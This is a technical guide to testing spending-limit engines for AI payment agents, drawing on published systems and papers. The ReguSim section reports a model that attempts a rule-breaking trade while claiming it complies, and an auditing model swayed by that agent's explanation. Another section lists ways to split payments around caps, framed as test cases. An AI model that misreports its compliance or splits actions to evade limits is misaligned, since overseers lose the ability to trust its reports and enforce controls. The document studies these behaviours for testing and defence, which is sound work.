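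Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this caution can leave money stuck in the budget. For rule B the effect is modest, since a $400 reservation drops out of the window a day later anyway. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly charges the maximum reserved amount when the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. According to *ActWithin* (2026), the agent payment protocol AP2 also restricts an agent from creating overlapping authorizations until it has an error receipt.

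The following tests start with a total of $1,000 and a new payment of $400.

| What happens to the $400 payment | Correct total | Likely wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| It fails before the instruction leaves the firm | $1,000 | $1,400, so later payments may suffer wrongful blocks |
| The bank doesn't reply | $1,400 | $1,000, so the agent can spend the $400 again |
| The reservation expires, then the bank completes the payment | $1,400 | $1,000, as above |
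| The same request arrives twice | $1,400, with one payment | $1,800, with two payments |
| The bank confirms the payment twice | $1,400 | $1,800, although only $1,400 has left the account |

If the total started at $1,600, a repeated $400 request would break rule B, so the engine would block it even if it had no protection against duplicates.

Engines usually recognize a repeated request by an identifier that stays the same on every retry. If the agent retries with a new identifier, the engine treats it as a separate payment, and the supplier may receive $400 twice. Rule B's total of $1,800 is then correct. To stop the second payment, the firm needs a rule against paying the same invoice twice.

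*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) tested budget reservations in a system that limits what agents' model and tool calls consume. The tests forced processes to compete for the same budget, delayed operations and cut connections. Spending stayed within the limit in all 122 groups of processes that kept their reservations to the end. Three weaker designs, including one that counted only settled spending, each overspent by 280 units. In two further cases, spending exceeded the limit because a reservation expired, another process used the freed budget, and the original process then finished late.

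The result is good evidence for the mechanism, but 122 successes are too few to establish a very low failure rate. Syed and Silaghi calculate that the true failure rate could be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. They ran every test on one physical machine, so the results don't cover clocks that disagree or networks that split.

### PayPal's counters for AI spending

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal limits what its own people spend on AI models. These budgets have no role in customer payments, but they are useful here because PayPal has published the formula in detail.

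The system tracks spending for each user, model and period in millionths of a dollar. A period is a day, week or month in the same time zone for all regions, so a budget resets at the same instant for everyone. For a budget that covers several models, the system adds up the user's spending on those models for the period and blocks a request if the total is at or above the limit.

This formula leaves out the cost of the new request. Someone who has spent $99 of a $100 budget can make a request that costs $5 and finish at $104. PayPal's gateway records the cost when the response ends, because the cost depends on how much text the model processed. A payment's amount is known beforehand, so rule B can include it in the check, and there is no reason to accept the overshoot.

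A new budget applies at once to spending already recorded in the current period. Suppose a manager cuts rule B's limit to $1,500 at 14:10 on Tuesday, when the firm's agent has a 24-hour total of $1,740. If the engine applies the new limit to past payments, the agent can pay nothing until 16:00, when Monday's $480 leaves the window. If the engine starts a fresh total, the agent can immediately spend another $1,500, which would bring the true 24-hour total to $3,240, far above even the old limit.

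PayPal's approach can block someone as soon as a rule takes effect, which is one reason the company tries new rules in shadow mode first. Marqeta's daily, weekly and monthly card limits can also block someone immediately, because they count spending from the start of the current period, but its lifetime limits start from zero.

Changes to an existing limit need a separate test, because documentation can be wrong about their effects. A customer asked on Marqeta's forum whether editing certain fields of a limit would reset the amount spent. stacy_love (2025), a Marqeta employee, looked into it and replied that editing any of six fields, including the length of the window, did not reset it. The company planned to remove the warning about resets from its documentation.

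Rule B's total could not be calculated from PayPal's counters, because a daily figure doesn't show what time each payment was made. A firm that stores every payment with its time, payee, account and agent can calculate any total it later needs.

### Random sequences and a property that must hold

Hand-written sequences cover only the problems the tester thought of. In property-based testing, the tester states something that must always be true, and a program generates random inputs to look for a case where it is false. The Haskell tool QuickCheck made the method popular.

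For rule B, the property is that no accepted sequence exceeds the limit. The program generates a sequence of payments and runs it through the engine. For each payment the engine allowed, the program adds up all allowed payments in the preceding 24 hours, including that payment, and checks that the sum is at most $2,000. Checking only at allowed payments is enough because the total rises only when the engine allows one. The program's calculation can be slow and simple, and it should share no code with the engine.

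An engine that blocks every payment would satisfy this property, so the tester also needs to check that every blocked payment would have broken at least one rule.

A failing sequence may contain sixty payments, most of them irrelevant to the failure. The program shrinks it by removing payments and reducing amounts, keeping each change that still produces a failure. For an engine that resets at midnight, the result might be four payments of $500 just before midnight and one of $0.01 just after. No shorter sequence could fail, because rule A limits each payment to $500 and it takes at least five to exceed $2,000. *Compositional Generator Equivalence (Extended Version)* (2026) calls shrinking essential, since failures can otherwise be arbitrarily large and hard to debug.

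Shrinking can also turn a valid failing input into invalid ones, and *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (2026) describes tools that waste time on them. In a payment test, a tool might delete a payment but leave its refund. The Python tool Hypothesis reduces this problem by shrinking through the same code that generated the sequence, so the rules for building a valid sequence still apply.

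Evenly distributed random inputs rarely test the limit. If the gaps between payments vary evenly from zero to 24 hours and the amounts from zero to $500, five payments in a row have a 1/24 chance of falling within 24 hours and a 1/120 chance of totaling more than $2,000. Only one group of five in 2,880 would therefore test the limit. A better generator produces bursts of payments a few minutes apart, many of them for exactly $500, and often places them near midnight or 24 hours after an earlier burst. It should also produce duplicates, failed payments and late records.

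The test generator should also try invalid values. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that lets one agent transfer part of its budget to another, and reports a bug in an early version that accepted negative amounts. Transferring minus $100 would have increased the first agent's allowance. A generator limited to valid amounts would not have found this bug.

Syed and Silaghi twice ran 6.4 million random steps through a model of their system and found no violation. They also removed ten parts of the design, one at a time, as in mutation testing. The tests detected every removal, which is more informative than the number of steps.

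Even so, as *How Far Must a Test Explore?* (2026) explains, a pass covers only the states that the random sequences reached. If the firm added a weekly limit of $10,000, no sequence of ten payments could test it, since ten payments of $500 come to $5,000.

### Splitting one payment into many

Anyone who knows the cap on a single payment has a reason to split a larger payment into smaller ones. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of three $90 purchases, each below a $100 cap, that together exceed a $250 daily limit. A running total catches this if it covers every route the money could take.

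To test that, the agent makes five $500 payments within 24 hours and changes something along the way. The engine should block the fifth payment every time.

| What changes during the sequence | Fault that lets the fifth payment through |
|---|---|
| Each payment goes to a different approved supplier | The engine keeps a separate total for each payee |
| The last two payments come from another of the firm's accounts | The engine keeps a separate total for each account |
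| Another of the firm's agents makes the last two payments | The engine keeps a separate total for each agent |
| The agent starts a new session before the last payment | The total starts again with each session |
| The agent gets a new card or credential before the last payment | The total belongs to the old credential |

Commercial products differ in which spending they count toward a limit. Lithic lets the customer choose whether a limit applies to each card separately or to all cards on an account. At Stripe, a limit on a cardholder covers all of that person's cards, and a limit on a card also counts spending on the cards it replaced. In Wang's design, a payment by a sub-agent also reduces the budget of the agent above it, so creating more sub-agents doesn't increase the total budget.

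Wang keeps a separate total for each currency or token. With a limit of $2,000 in each of two dollar-backed tokens, an agent could spend $4,000 in total. A firm that wants a single limit across currencies has to choose an exchange rate and test the limit with payments in different currencies.

Some splits pass even when the total includes every payment. Two payments of $450 for a $900 invoice together use less than half of rule B's limit. To stop this, the firm needs to total the payments for each invoice. But suppliers sometimes ask for a deposit and a later balance, so a strict limit of $500 per invoice would also block legitimate payments. The firm might send these cases to a person, and the tests would then need to include both a deliberate split and an ordinary deposit.

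An agent can also spread payments over a longer period. Four $500 payments a day never break rule B but add up to $14,000 in a week. Wang's seven-day and monthly totals would limit this, though the invented firm has no such rule.

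## Simulating a stream of transactions with known violations

A tester can check how a control performs over months of ordinary spending by planting a few violations in a simulated stream of transactions, then counting how many violations the control catches and how many legitimate transactions it stops. The tests described so far don't show this because they use short sequences, each built to expose a particular fault.

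Brex's *How we test our agents* argues for this approach. Brex sells company cards and expense software, and it built a simulator to test an AI agent that reviews employees' expenses. Single test cases were a poor fit because the agent makes judgments, and the same $47 coffee purchase can get different outcomes on different runs. Past expenses were also a poor fit because few have fraud labels, and those labels mostly cover fraud somebody had already caught.

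*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a simulation of 1.56 million bank payments, shows how much this bias can matter. It contains 2,995 criminal payments, but a payment gets a fraud label only if an older rules engine flags it and an investigator agrees. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments, about 434, received a label, and the rest were recorded as legitimate. Judged by those records, about 85% of the alerts from a new system that caught all 2,995 would look wrong, while a system that caught only the same 434 would get a perfect score. The 14.5% depends on the simulation's settings, and a real bank cannot measure its own figure.

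### Brex's simulated company

Brex starts with ordinary types of expense, such as team lunches, software subscriptions and hotel stays, and gives each a set of valid ranges. For example, a coffee costs $5 to $30, happens on a weekday and comes from a short list of coffee shops. A compliant expense stays inside every range. To create a violation, the simulator puts one value outside its range, such as by raising the amount, moving the date to a Saturday or charging the wrong budget. The simulator records which value it changed, so each violation has a definite label.

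Violations this simple would be easy to spot, so some come with a cover story, such as a memo citing a nonexistent section of the expense policy. Faults also tend to occur together. An inflated expense has a 25% chance of also lacking a receipt, which is meant to imitate people who are careless in consistent ways.

The tester then describes the company, which in Brex's example has 500 employees, 2% of them potential abusers. Each abuser has a 5% chance of committing fraud on each transaction, and the simulation covers 90 days. A number called the seed fixes all the random choices. The same seed always produces the same expenses, so the tester can give two versions of the agent an identical test. The agent processes the 90 days of expenses in date order, which takes hours.

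Brex grades the results by precision and recall, and checks whether the agent's written summaries are complete and cite the right evidence. A run fails if it falls short on any of these. Brex runs the simulations on a schedule, and runs a smaller set whenever an engineer proposes a change to the agent's reasoning.

According to Brex, the first run exposed a failure that would otherwise have reached production. Later runs found legitimate expenses that the agent wrongly flagged, security weaknesses in how it weighed different sources of data, and combinations of expense types on which its reasoning failed. Brex is reporting on its own product and gives no error rates, so a reader can't tell how often the agent still misses violations.

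### How many violations a test needs

Recall is the share of violations that a system catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that turn out to be violations.

Brex doesn't say how many expenses each employee files, so this example assumes 60 over the 90 days. The ten abusers then file 600 expenses, of which 5%, or about 30, are violations. If the agent catches 27, its recall is 90%. But another seed would produce different violations, and the 95% confidence interval for the agent's true recall runs from roughly 74% to 97%. The test can't distinguish an agent that misses one violation in four from one that misses one in 25. Even if the agent caught all 30, its true recall could be as low as 89%.

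Results for a single type of violation are much less certain. If the 30 violations are spread evenly over six types, there are five of each, and catching four of the five gives an interval from 38% to 96%. The tester can easily reduce the uncertainty by running more seeds. Twenty seeds would produce about 600 violations, and catching 540 of them would give an interval from 87% to 92%.

Precision also depends on how many violations the tester plants. On the same assumption, the 500 employees file 30,000 expenses. If the agent catches 27 of the 30 violations and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate expenses, it raises about 300 false alarms and its precision is 8%. If the tester makes 20% of the employees abusers instead of 2%, there are 300 violations and the agent catches 270. False alarms stay just under 300, so precision rises to 48% even though the agent is no better. A precision figure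 from a simulation is therefore useful only if the planted rate is close to the real one, and few firms know their real rate.

### A stream for the supplier-paying agent

A policy engine is deterministic, so one that catches 27 of 30 known violations will miss the same three every time, and each miss is a bug to trace and fix. A correct engine catches every violation of the written rules, so a simulated stream is more informative when it also includes transactions that the firm wants to prevent but may not have written a rule against.

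The invented firm could start with ordinary invoices for paper, courier services and so on, and alter some of them.

| Change to an ordinary $300 payment | Do rules A to D stop it? |
|---|---|
| The amount becomes $620 | Yes, rule A |
| The payee becomes a company not on the list | Yes, rule D |
| The amount becomes $480 | No, unless it breaks the 24-hour limit |
| The agent pays the same invoice again the next week | No |
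| The supplier never delivered the goods | No |

If the stream contained equal numbers of these five, a flawless engine would have a recall of about 40%. If the ordinary payments include the cleaner's $650 bill, the firm learns before deployment that rule A doesn't suit its business. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) uses a similar design for company purchasing. It creates suppliers and staff, simulates each purchase through to payment, and plants six types of procurement fraud and compliance failure.

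Rules B and C make labeling harder because the correct verdict on a payment can depend on which earlier payments the engine allowed. Suppose the simulator plans five payments of $500 in one day and labels the fifth as a violation of rule B. If a bug makes the engine block the third payment, the total before the fifth is only $1,500, and the engine is right to allow the fifth. A tester using labels fixed in advance would count that as a second error, so the tester should work out the correct verdict during the run, from the payments the engine has allowed.

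### Separating an agent's words from its actions

When an engine blocks an agent's proposed action, a single pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether the agent or the engine worked correctly. In *ReguSim*, a simulation of share trading, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the reasoning an agent states, the order it submits, what the engine does with the order, and the evidence that a separate monitor sees. They first posted the work in August 2026, and the current version includes runs from the end of September.

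Each session gives an agent $100,000 and 30 decisions over ten simulated days. The engine checks every order against fixed rules. In one setting, these rules include a ban on trading when the price has moved more than 10% in a day. In one example, a DeepSeek model noted that the price had risen 15.4%, well beyond the limit, then tried to sell 900 shares and stated that the order complied with every rule. Because the engine rejected the order, a test limited to completed trades would not have revealed any problem with the agent.

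On average, the engine rejected 8.9% of the orders submitted by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% of those from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9% of those from Kimi K3. Astra's figure is low partly because it submitted no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, which Luo and colleagues count as having no rejections. A payment agent could also have a low rejection rate because it often attempts no payments.

In a second task, language models judged whether each of 900 marked records belonged to a pattern of market manipulation. They were scored on F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Kimi K3 and Claude Fable scored almost the same, at 70.9% and 70.0%, but would behave very differently in practice. Kimi caught 91.7% of the manipulation with a precision of 59.5%, while Claude Fable's precision and recall were both about 75%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored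 62.4% and Astra 60.6%.

A simple statistical model scored 89.2%, far better than any of the language models. It had the advantage of training on 900 labelled records from the same generator, which builds each kind of manipulation from templates. It scored 100% on two of the five kinds, but that probably reflects the templates more than an ability to detect real manipulation. In an earlier version of the test, account names hinted at each trader's role, and replacing them with neutral names lowered the language models' scores by 8 to 18 percentage points.

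In the third task, models audited 256 recorded orders, half of which the engine had rejected. Given the rules, the account state and the order, Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 rejected orders. When it could also read the trading agent's explanation, it accepted 19. Telling it to explicitly check the order reduced this to 2. Luo and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind in the other three models. Still, a firm that uses a language model to review blocked payments could test it with and without the agent's explanation.

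### Public generators of transaction data

Banks rarely release real transactions, so researchers have published artificial ones. Most are meant to train software to detect money laundering, the practice of moving criminal money to hide its origin.

PaySim, from 2016, simulates the customers of a mobile-money service, basing their behaviour on a real dataset. *Anti-Money Laundering Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025) points out that each account in the data it produced sends only one transaction. That data is useless for testing rules B and C, because no account has an earlier payment to add.

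IBM's AMLSim needs no real data. It builds a network of accounts and places known patterns in it, such as one account paying many others or money travelling in a circle. Some patterns occur among both honest and criminal accounts, because a firm paying its staff also sends money to many people. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) object in *AMLgentex* that no money enters or leaves AMLSim's network and that the patterns it produces don't always match the ones the user asked for.

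IBM's later generator, AMLworld, simulates a small economy in which companies pay salaries and buy supplies while some participants earn money from crimes such as smuggling and extortion. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) explains that the generator tracks criminal money through later payments. If A pays B $100 of it and B passes $50 to C, the generator labels both payments as laundering. IBM released six datasets but kept the generator private, so outside testers can't use it to create new violations.

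In *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) fitted a statistical model to 20,000 alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord and the transactions behind them. They then drew more than 16 million artificial transactions from the model.

Newer generators model each customer's behaviour in more detail. In *AMLNet* (2025), each simulated customer decides when, whom and how much to pay based on their own finances and habits. AMLgentex extends AMLSim with salaries, everyday spending and labels that are sometimes wrong. A bank can tune AMLgentex to match its own records. When no such records are available, Östman and colleagues adjust the simulated crime until a simple detector's false-positive rate matches the rate real banks report, often 90% to 98%.

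*PersonaLedger* (Yuan, Farnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate people's spending. The model generates a day's purchases from a description of a person, and an ordinary program checks them against the person's balance, credit limit and bills. If a check fails, the program sends the purchases back to the model for correction. Without this program, the model generated grocery purchases far too often and got account balances wrong. The published dataset has 30 million transactions from 23,000 fictional people.

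All of these generators produce records for a detector to classify. *FraudBench* (2026) gives an agent a working bank database, tools that change it, and long policy documents to follow, arguing that classifying records doesn't test whether an agent acts safely. This setup is closer to what the invented firm needs because a payment agent, unlike a row in a dataset, can respond to a blocked payment.

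### How far the results carry over to real payments

An engine that adds up payments incorrectly in a simulation will do the same in production, even if the simulation is unrealistic. Realism matters for estimating rates, such as how often a rule will block a legitimate payment, and for whether the stream includes the situations that trigger a bug.

Jensen and colleagues trained six kinds of model to predict which alerts the bank had reported to the authorities, once on artificial data and once on real data, and tested both versions on real alerts. Guessing would score 50%. A random forest scored 75.0% after training on real data but 58.9% after training on artificial data, and logistic regression fell from 74.8% to 64.5%. Among the models trained on artificial data, those that did better on artificial alerts also did better on real ones, so the dataset has some value for comparing methods.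 However, the method that did best after training on artificial data was not the one that did best after training on real data.

The artificial data also lost the peaks at round amounts that real customers favour, such as 100 or 500 kroner, because the statistical model smoothed them away. This matters for rule A because a smoothed stream may never include a payment of exactly $500.00, the only amount that reveals a strict less-than comparison.

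Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, tested rules much like B and C, including limits of three payments per card in an hour and $1,000 in 24 hours. Sajja measured how often fraudulent cards broke each rule. The average difference was 1.1 percentage points between two random halves of the real data, but about 22 to 25 points (20 to 23 times as large) between the real data and the output of four popular generators. These generators create each transaction separately, so the rapid bursts typical of fraud disappear, and a limit that looks sensible on the artificial data can be far too loose for real fraud. However, the generators never saw card numbers, and Sajja assigned the artificial transactions to cards afterwards, so the generators had little chance to learn how a single card is used over time. The result is a reason to avoid this method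 of generating a stream, but it doesn't apply to simulators that follow each customer from day to day.

A language model's built-in assumptions about normal behaviour can affect the transactions it simulates. In *Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators*, Bouzid, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran PersonaLedger on profiles built from an existing set of transactions and compared its output with that set. The simulated purchases bunched between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., and about 80% of the simulated people were retired, against about 50% in the original. A fraud detector trained on this output scored between 0.51 and 0.70, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, while one trained on data from a conventional statistical method scored 0.87 to 0.89. The comparison is rough, since the second detector had sixteen times as many training examples and the original transactions were also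 simulated. The missing night-time purchases still matter for testing payment rules, because a stream with no payments around midnight would not reveal that an engine wrongly resets rule B's total at that hour.

Matching a few overall statistics is weaker evidence of realism. Altman and colleagues report that two laundering patterns account for one in 21,440 transactions in one of their datasets, close to the rate of about one in 21,000 that other researchers found at an Italian bank. But they note that the search at the bank may have missed some cases, so the true rate there may have been higher. *TransXion* (2026), a newer laundering benchmark, credits AMLworld and SynthAML, the dataset from Spar Nord, with reducing the gap between artificial and real data.

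Independent checks of whether synthetic data is realistic are scarce in the wider field too. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (2026) reviewed 37 studies and classed the data in 24 of them as realistic, but based only on its creators' claims. No study described here measured a policy engine's error rates on both a simulated stream and real payments.

### Violations that nobody imagined

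The main objection to simulation is that it is circular. A simulator plants only the violations its builders thought of, and if they also wrote the rules, both may have the same gap. Suppose a thief persuades the invented firm to replace an approved supplier's bank details with the thief's own. The supplier's name is still on the approved list, so if rule D checks only names, it allows every payment to the thief. If the builders didn't think of this fraud, no such payment appears in the stream, and the engine can score 100%. Brex concludes from its nightly simulations that real fraudsters won't fool its agent, which follows only if real fraudsters behave like the simulated ones.

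One reply is that historical data covers an even narrower range of schemes. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) points out that a simulator can include plausible schemes that do not yet appear in any records, and Altman and colleagues make the same point about "what-if" patterns. This is a good reason to prefer a simulator to old fraud labels, although someone still has to think of each scheme.

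Simulation can find unexpected failures, though mostly in response to expected kinds of misconduct, because people can plan a violation without foreseeing everything that follows from it. Brex wrote each type of expense and each violation itself, and the simulation still produced combinations that broke the agent's reasoning. In a stream of payments, a planted violation might land just as an older payment leaves the 24-hour window and a third is waiting for the bank to confirm it, without anyone having written that case.

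Testers can also measure how well a system detects schemes it was not built for. Östman and colleagues had their simulated launderers use three patterns for the first eight weeks and then switch to new ones. They trained detectors on those eight weeks and tested them on later periods. Performance fell as the new patterns replaced the old, recovered for a while because the new patterns begin with similar steps, and then fell again. A firm could test its rules in a similar way by showing the rule writers only half of a list of known frauds and planting the other half in the stream. The result would give some idea of how the rules handle frauds their writers hadn't considered, though it would only cover frauds already known to whoever compiled the list.

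Real criminals change their behaviour when something stops working. Östman and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated launderers don't learn from being caught. Abolfadl gives each type of crime an evasive version, with longer delays, new accounts and amounts just below the reporting limits, but these versions are fixed before the run begins. To find violations that weren't built into the simulator, a firm has to use its own recorded traffic or pay outsiders to attack the system.

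## Replaying past traffic, shadow mode and regression suites

A firm's own payment records contain unusual but legitimate cases that test writers are unlikely to invent. The insurer bills a whole year at once, and rule A would block that payment. Eleven invoices fall due on the last Friday of the month, and rule C would block the sixth if the agent tried to pay them all within ten minutes. A supplier listed as "Hart & Sons" signs its invoices "Hart and Sons", so rule D would block payment if the engine compared names letter by letter. Only the last is a wrongful block, because the policy permits payments to Hart, but the firm would want to know about all three before deployment.

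Real traffic gives the best measure of how often a rule set will block legitimate payments. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, which presents a tool for generating test cases, acknowledges that synthetic interactions can miss failures that appear only in production. Past records are much less useful for measuring how often the rules will allow payments they should block, because most firms have recorded few attacks.

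Before the first deployment, the firm has no agent traffic to replay, but it can use the payments its staff made over the past year. These include the amounts and payees the agent will handle. They are less reliable for testing rules B and C, because a clerk may release eleven payments in one batch while an agent pays each invoice as it arrives.

### Comparing verdicts on the same records

In a replay, the tester runs recorded calls through the old and new rule sets and looks at the verdicts that differ. Suppose the invented firm wants to cut rule A's limit from $500 to $400 and replays the five calls its agent made on Monday and Tuesday, all to approved payees. Changed verdicts are in bold.

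| Time | Amount | Limit of $500 | Limit of $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | $480 | allow | **block** |
| Tuesday 10:00 | $450 | allow | **block** |
| Tuesday 11:30 | $390 | allow | allow |
| Tuesday 14:00 | $420 | allow | **block** |
| Tuesday 14:20 | $300 | block (rule B) | **allow** |

The three new blocks are expected, and the accounts department can say whether they would be acceptable. The new allow is unexpected, because the firm only tightened a rule. It happens because the engine has already blocked $1,350 of earlier payments under the new limit, so the $300 payment brings the 24-hour total to $690 instead of $2,040, and rule B permits it.

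To find this, the tester has to recalculate the total from the new verdicts, because a replay that reuses the logged total of $1,740 would block the $300 again. Both versions are worth running. Using the logged total shows the new rule's verdict on each payment given the actual total at the time, while recalculating it includes the effects of earlier blocks on later payments.

Summary counts would hide much of this, because four verdicts changed in the table but the number of allowed payments fell only from four to two. Lithic's *Backtesting Authorization Rules* describes a tool that compares the live version of a card rule with a draft. In its sample report, the live version approves 800 transactions and declines 50, while the draft approves 750 and declines 100. The draft could have declined 50 payments that the live version approved, or declined 70 of those and approved 20 that the live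 version declined. The report also includes some example transactions, but a tester needs the full list of changed verdicts.

### What the log has to contain

A replay is only as good as the record of what the engine knew at the time.

| The log needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The call exactly as it arrived | An amount sent as text may become a number in the replay, and the original format error disappears |
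| The time on the engine's clock | If the replay uses today's time, all the old payments are outside rule B's window and the total is zero |
| The amounts and times of earlier payments | The engine cannot evaluate rules B and C |
| The payee list as it stood that day | A supplier that joined the list in June looks approved in March |
| The versions of the rules and the engine | The tester cannot reproduce the original verdict |
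| The original verdict and the reason for it | The tester has nothing to compare the replay with |

The tester should replay past traffic through the old rules before trying the new ones. Since the engine is deterministic, every verdict should match the log. If one doesn't, either the log is incomplete or the replay tool has a fault, and the results for the new rules would be unreliable too.

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the log of a widely used open-source policy engine. Each entry contains the input, the result, the time and an identifier for the version of the rules. The identifier is useful only if the firm also keeps the old rule files. The log can also store values that might differ on a second run, such as another server's reply to a query, and the documentation lists decision replay as one reason to store them. But if an entry is too large to upload, the engine drops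 those values and sends the rest. A firm can also mask sensitive fields, but if it replaces every payee's name with the same placeholder, nobody can replay rule D. Replacing each name with a consistent code would protect the names and still allow comparison with the payee list, provided the firm coded the list in the same way.

Rules that depend on running totals are the hardest to replay. Lithic generally can't replay its limits on spending over time, because it would need to have calculated the totals for each past transaction. Its report omits transactions that lack the required data, so a tester should check how many are missing. Lithic also tests each rule in isolation, and its records don't include payments that the card network or merchant declined before they reached Lithic.

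### Stripe's tests on past card payments

Unlike the invented firm, card-fraud teams often have records that show how a payment turned out. Radar, Stripe's fraud-screening system, runs a proposed rule on the last six months of charges, according to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*. Stripe then sorts the matching payments into those that led to a dispute or fraud warning, those the business refunded, those that failed or that Radar blocked, and those that succeeded. The business can weigh the fraud the rule would have stopped against the good customers it would have turned away.

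Some of these outcomes are provisional, because a payment counts as a success until someone refunds it or identifies it as fraudulent. Last week's payments will therefore show fewer failures than those from five months ago.

Loosening a rule is harder to test than tightening one. If a business wants to allow payments that Stripe's Radar used to block, Stripe warns that it cannot know which of them would have been fraudulent. Stripe can estimate how often its risk scores are wrong by running experiments across its whole network, but a single firm has no such network. For supplier payments, paperwork is a better source of evidence. If the engine blocked a $550 invoice last month, someone can check whether the goods arrived.

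### Shadow mode and Amazon's LOG_ONLY setting

Shadow mode works on live calls, so the clock, payee list and earlier payments are all available and nobody has to reconstruct them later.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes shadow mode in Amazon's policy engine for agents. Each policy is either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The engine evaluates both kinds on every request, but only ACTIVE policies decide the verdict. For each LOG_ONLY policy, the engine counts how many requests it matched and how many verdicts it would have changed, which AWS calls decision flips.

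Suppose the firm keeps its $500 prohibition active and adds a $400 one as LOG_ONLY. A $450 payment goes through and adds one match and one flip. A $600 payment adds a match but no flip, because the active rule blocks it anyway. AWS treats flips as the main signal for deciding when to enforce a policy, and says that if they stay at zero, the policy won't block current traffic.

That zero can understate a policy's effect. AWS separately counts requests whose evaluation was incomplete, and flips may be missing from those. The engine also tests each logged policy against the active ones but not against other logged policies. Suppose the firm logs a permission for a new group of suppliers and a prohibition on paying them more than $200. The prohibition will show no flips, because default deny already blocks every payment to that group. Once the firm activates the permission, enforcing the prohibition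 would block payments over $200 that the permission allows.

For the same reason, the firm can't use the setting to see the effect of a looser limit. Any active prohibition is enough to block a call, so a logged cap of $600 changes nothing while the $500 cap is active. To test the higher cap, the firm would need to replay past traffic or send copies of the calls to a second engine.

Shadow mode also tends to overstate how many payments a tighter limit on a running total would block, because the total includes payments that the tighter limit would have stopped. Suppose the firm tries a $1,500 limit for rule B in shadow mode while the $2,000 limit stays in force. The agent pays $500 at 09:00, 10:00 and 11:00, then $400 at noon, which the shadow rule flags because the total is now $1,900. At 09:30 the next day the agent pays $450, bringing the total to $1,850, so the shadow rule flags this payment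 too. If the $1,500 limit had been in force, the engine would have stopped the noon payment, and the $450 payment would have brought the total to only $1,450, which is within the limit.

AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of traffic when choosing a threshold for policies that use a classifier's confidence score. Weeks may be too short for payments, because a two-week trial has only about a 15% chance of including a quarterly bill. Even if the trial covers 300 legitimate payments and flags none, the policy could still block up to 1% of legitimate payments, at 95% confidence. Replaying last year's records takes minutes and includes all four quarterly bills, so it makes sense to do that first.

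AWS uses the name LOG_ONLY for two settings that are dangerous to confuse. One applies to a single policy, while the other stops the whole engine from enforcing any policy, including active ones. Someone who meant to try out a single rule but chose the engine setting would leave the agent with no limits. After any change to either setting, the tester should send a $600 payment through a test account and confirm that the engine blocks it.

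Products also differ in whether new rules go live automatically. AWS enforces new policies immediately unless the user sets them to LOG_ONLY, and Stripe applies new rules to every matching payment by default. By contrast, customers of the payment processor Checkout.com can't edit a live fraud strategy directly and have to put a test version through shadow testing first, according to *Build and test risk strategies*.

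### PayPal's rollout of budget rules

PayPal uses all of these methods for its staff's AI budgets. Sasidharan and colleagues attribute much of this to one design choice, keeping decisions free of side effects. The gateway collects the facts, such as who is asking and how much that person has spent, and passes them to the policy engine, Open Policy Agent. The engine only returns a decision, and the gateway then updates the counters and sends any emails.

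PayPal can therefore evaluate a request twice without charging a budget twice. A payment engine that reserves money as part of its decision can't, because replaying calls through it would reserve the money again. A tester would need to replay them against a separate copy of the ledger.

When PayPal moved from an older engine to Open Policy Agent, it kept both running behind a switch. Its tests required both engines to make the same decisions, with enforcement on and off, and further tests checked that updated rules loaded correctly. This kind of comparison is good at catching accidental changes, but it preserves old mistakes. If the firm's old engine wrongly reset rule B at midnight, a new engine would have to do the same to pass.

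Administrators can also test a draft rule against current usage to see who would already be over the limit. The result depends on the date, since hardly anyone will have reached even a strict monthly limit by the second day of the month.

New controls then run in shadow mode, and PayPal switches on enforcement last. During the trial, staff and administrators can see how close each person is to the limit. People who see the figure may cut their spending, and the trial would then predict too few blocks. Every error in the trial also indicates a future block, because when PayPal's engine can't evaluate a spending rule, it logs the error in shadow mode but denies the request once enforcement is on.

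Sasidharan and colleagues list shadow mode among their main lessons but don't say how many bad rules it caught. Their account is good evidence that shadow mode is practical at a company with more than 12,000 developers, but weaker evidence of how much harm it prevents.

### Building a regression suite

Useful cases from all these tests belong in a regression suite.

| Kind of case | Example | Expected result |
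|---|---|---|
| Edge | $500.00, then $500.01, to an approved supplier | Allow, then block |
| Past incident | The bank doesn't reply and the agent repeats a $400 request | One payment, and the total rises by $400 |
| Known attack | An invoice gives new bank details for an approved supplier | Block |
| Legitimate exception | The cleaner's monthly bill of $650 | Ask a person, if the firm has agreed to this exception |

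Even if rule D checks only names and lets this attack through, the firm should keep "block" as the expected result and mark the case as a known gap. If it recorded "allow" to match what the engine does today, the test would report a later fix as a failure.

The same problem can arise when software records the cases. clawpatrol's *Testing* describes a command for checking changes to a gateway that controls agents' requests to websites, databases and servers. The user runs real requests through the gateway and saves each one as a file, together with the verdict and the name of the rule that produced it. After a policy change, the command replays the files and reports a failure if the verdict or the rule differs. A failure can stop the change from going live. Comparing the rule's name is useful because it catches a request that the gateway now blocks for the wrong reason. But if the original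 verdict was wrong, the suite will keep treating it as correct until someone notices the mistake.

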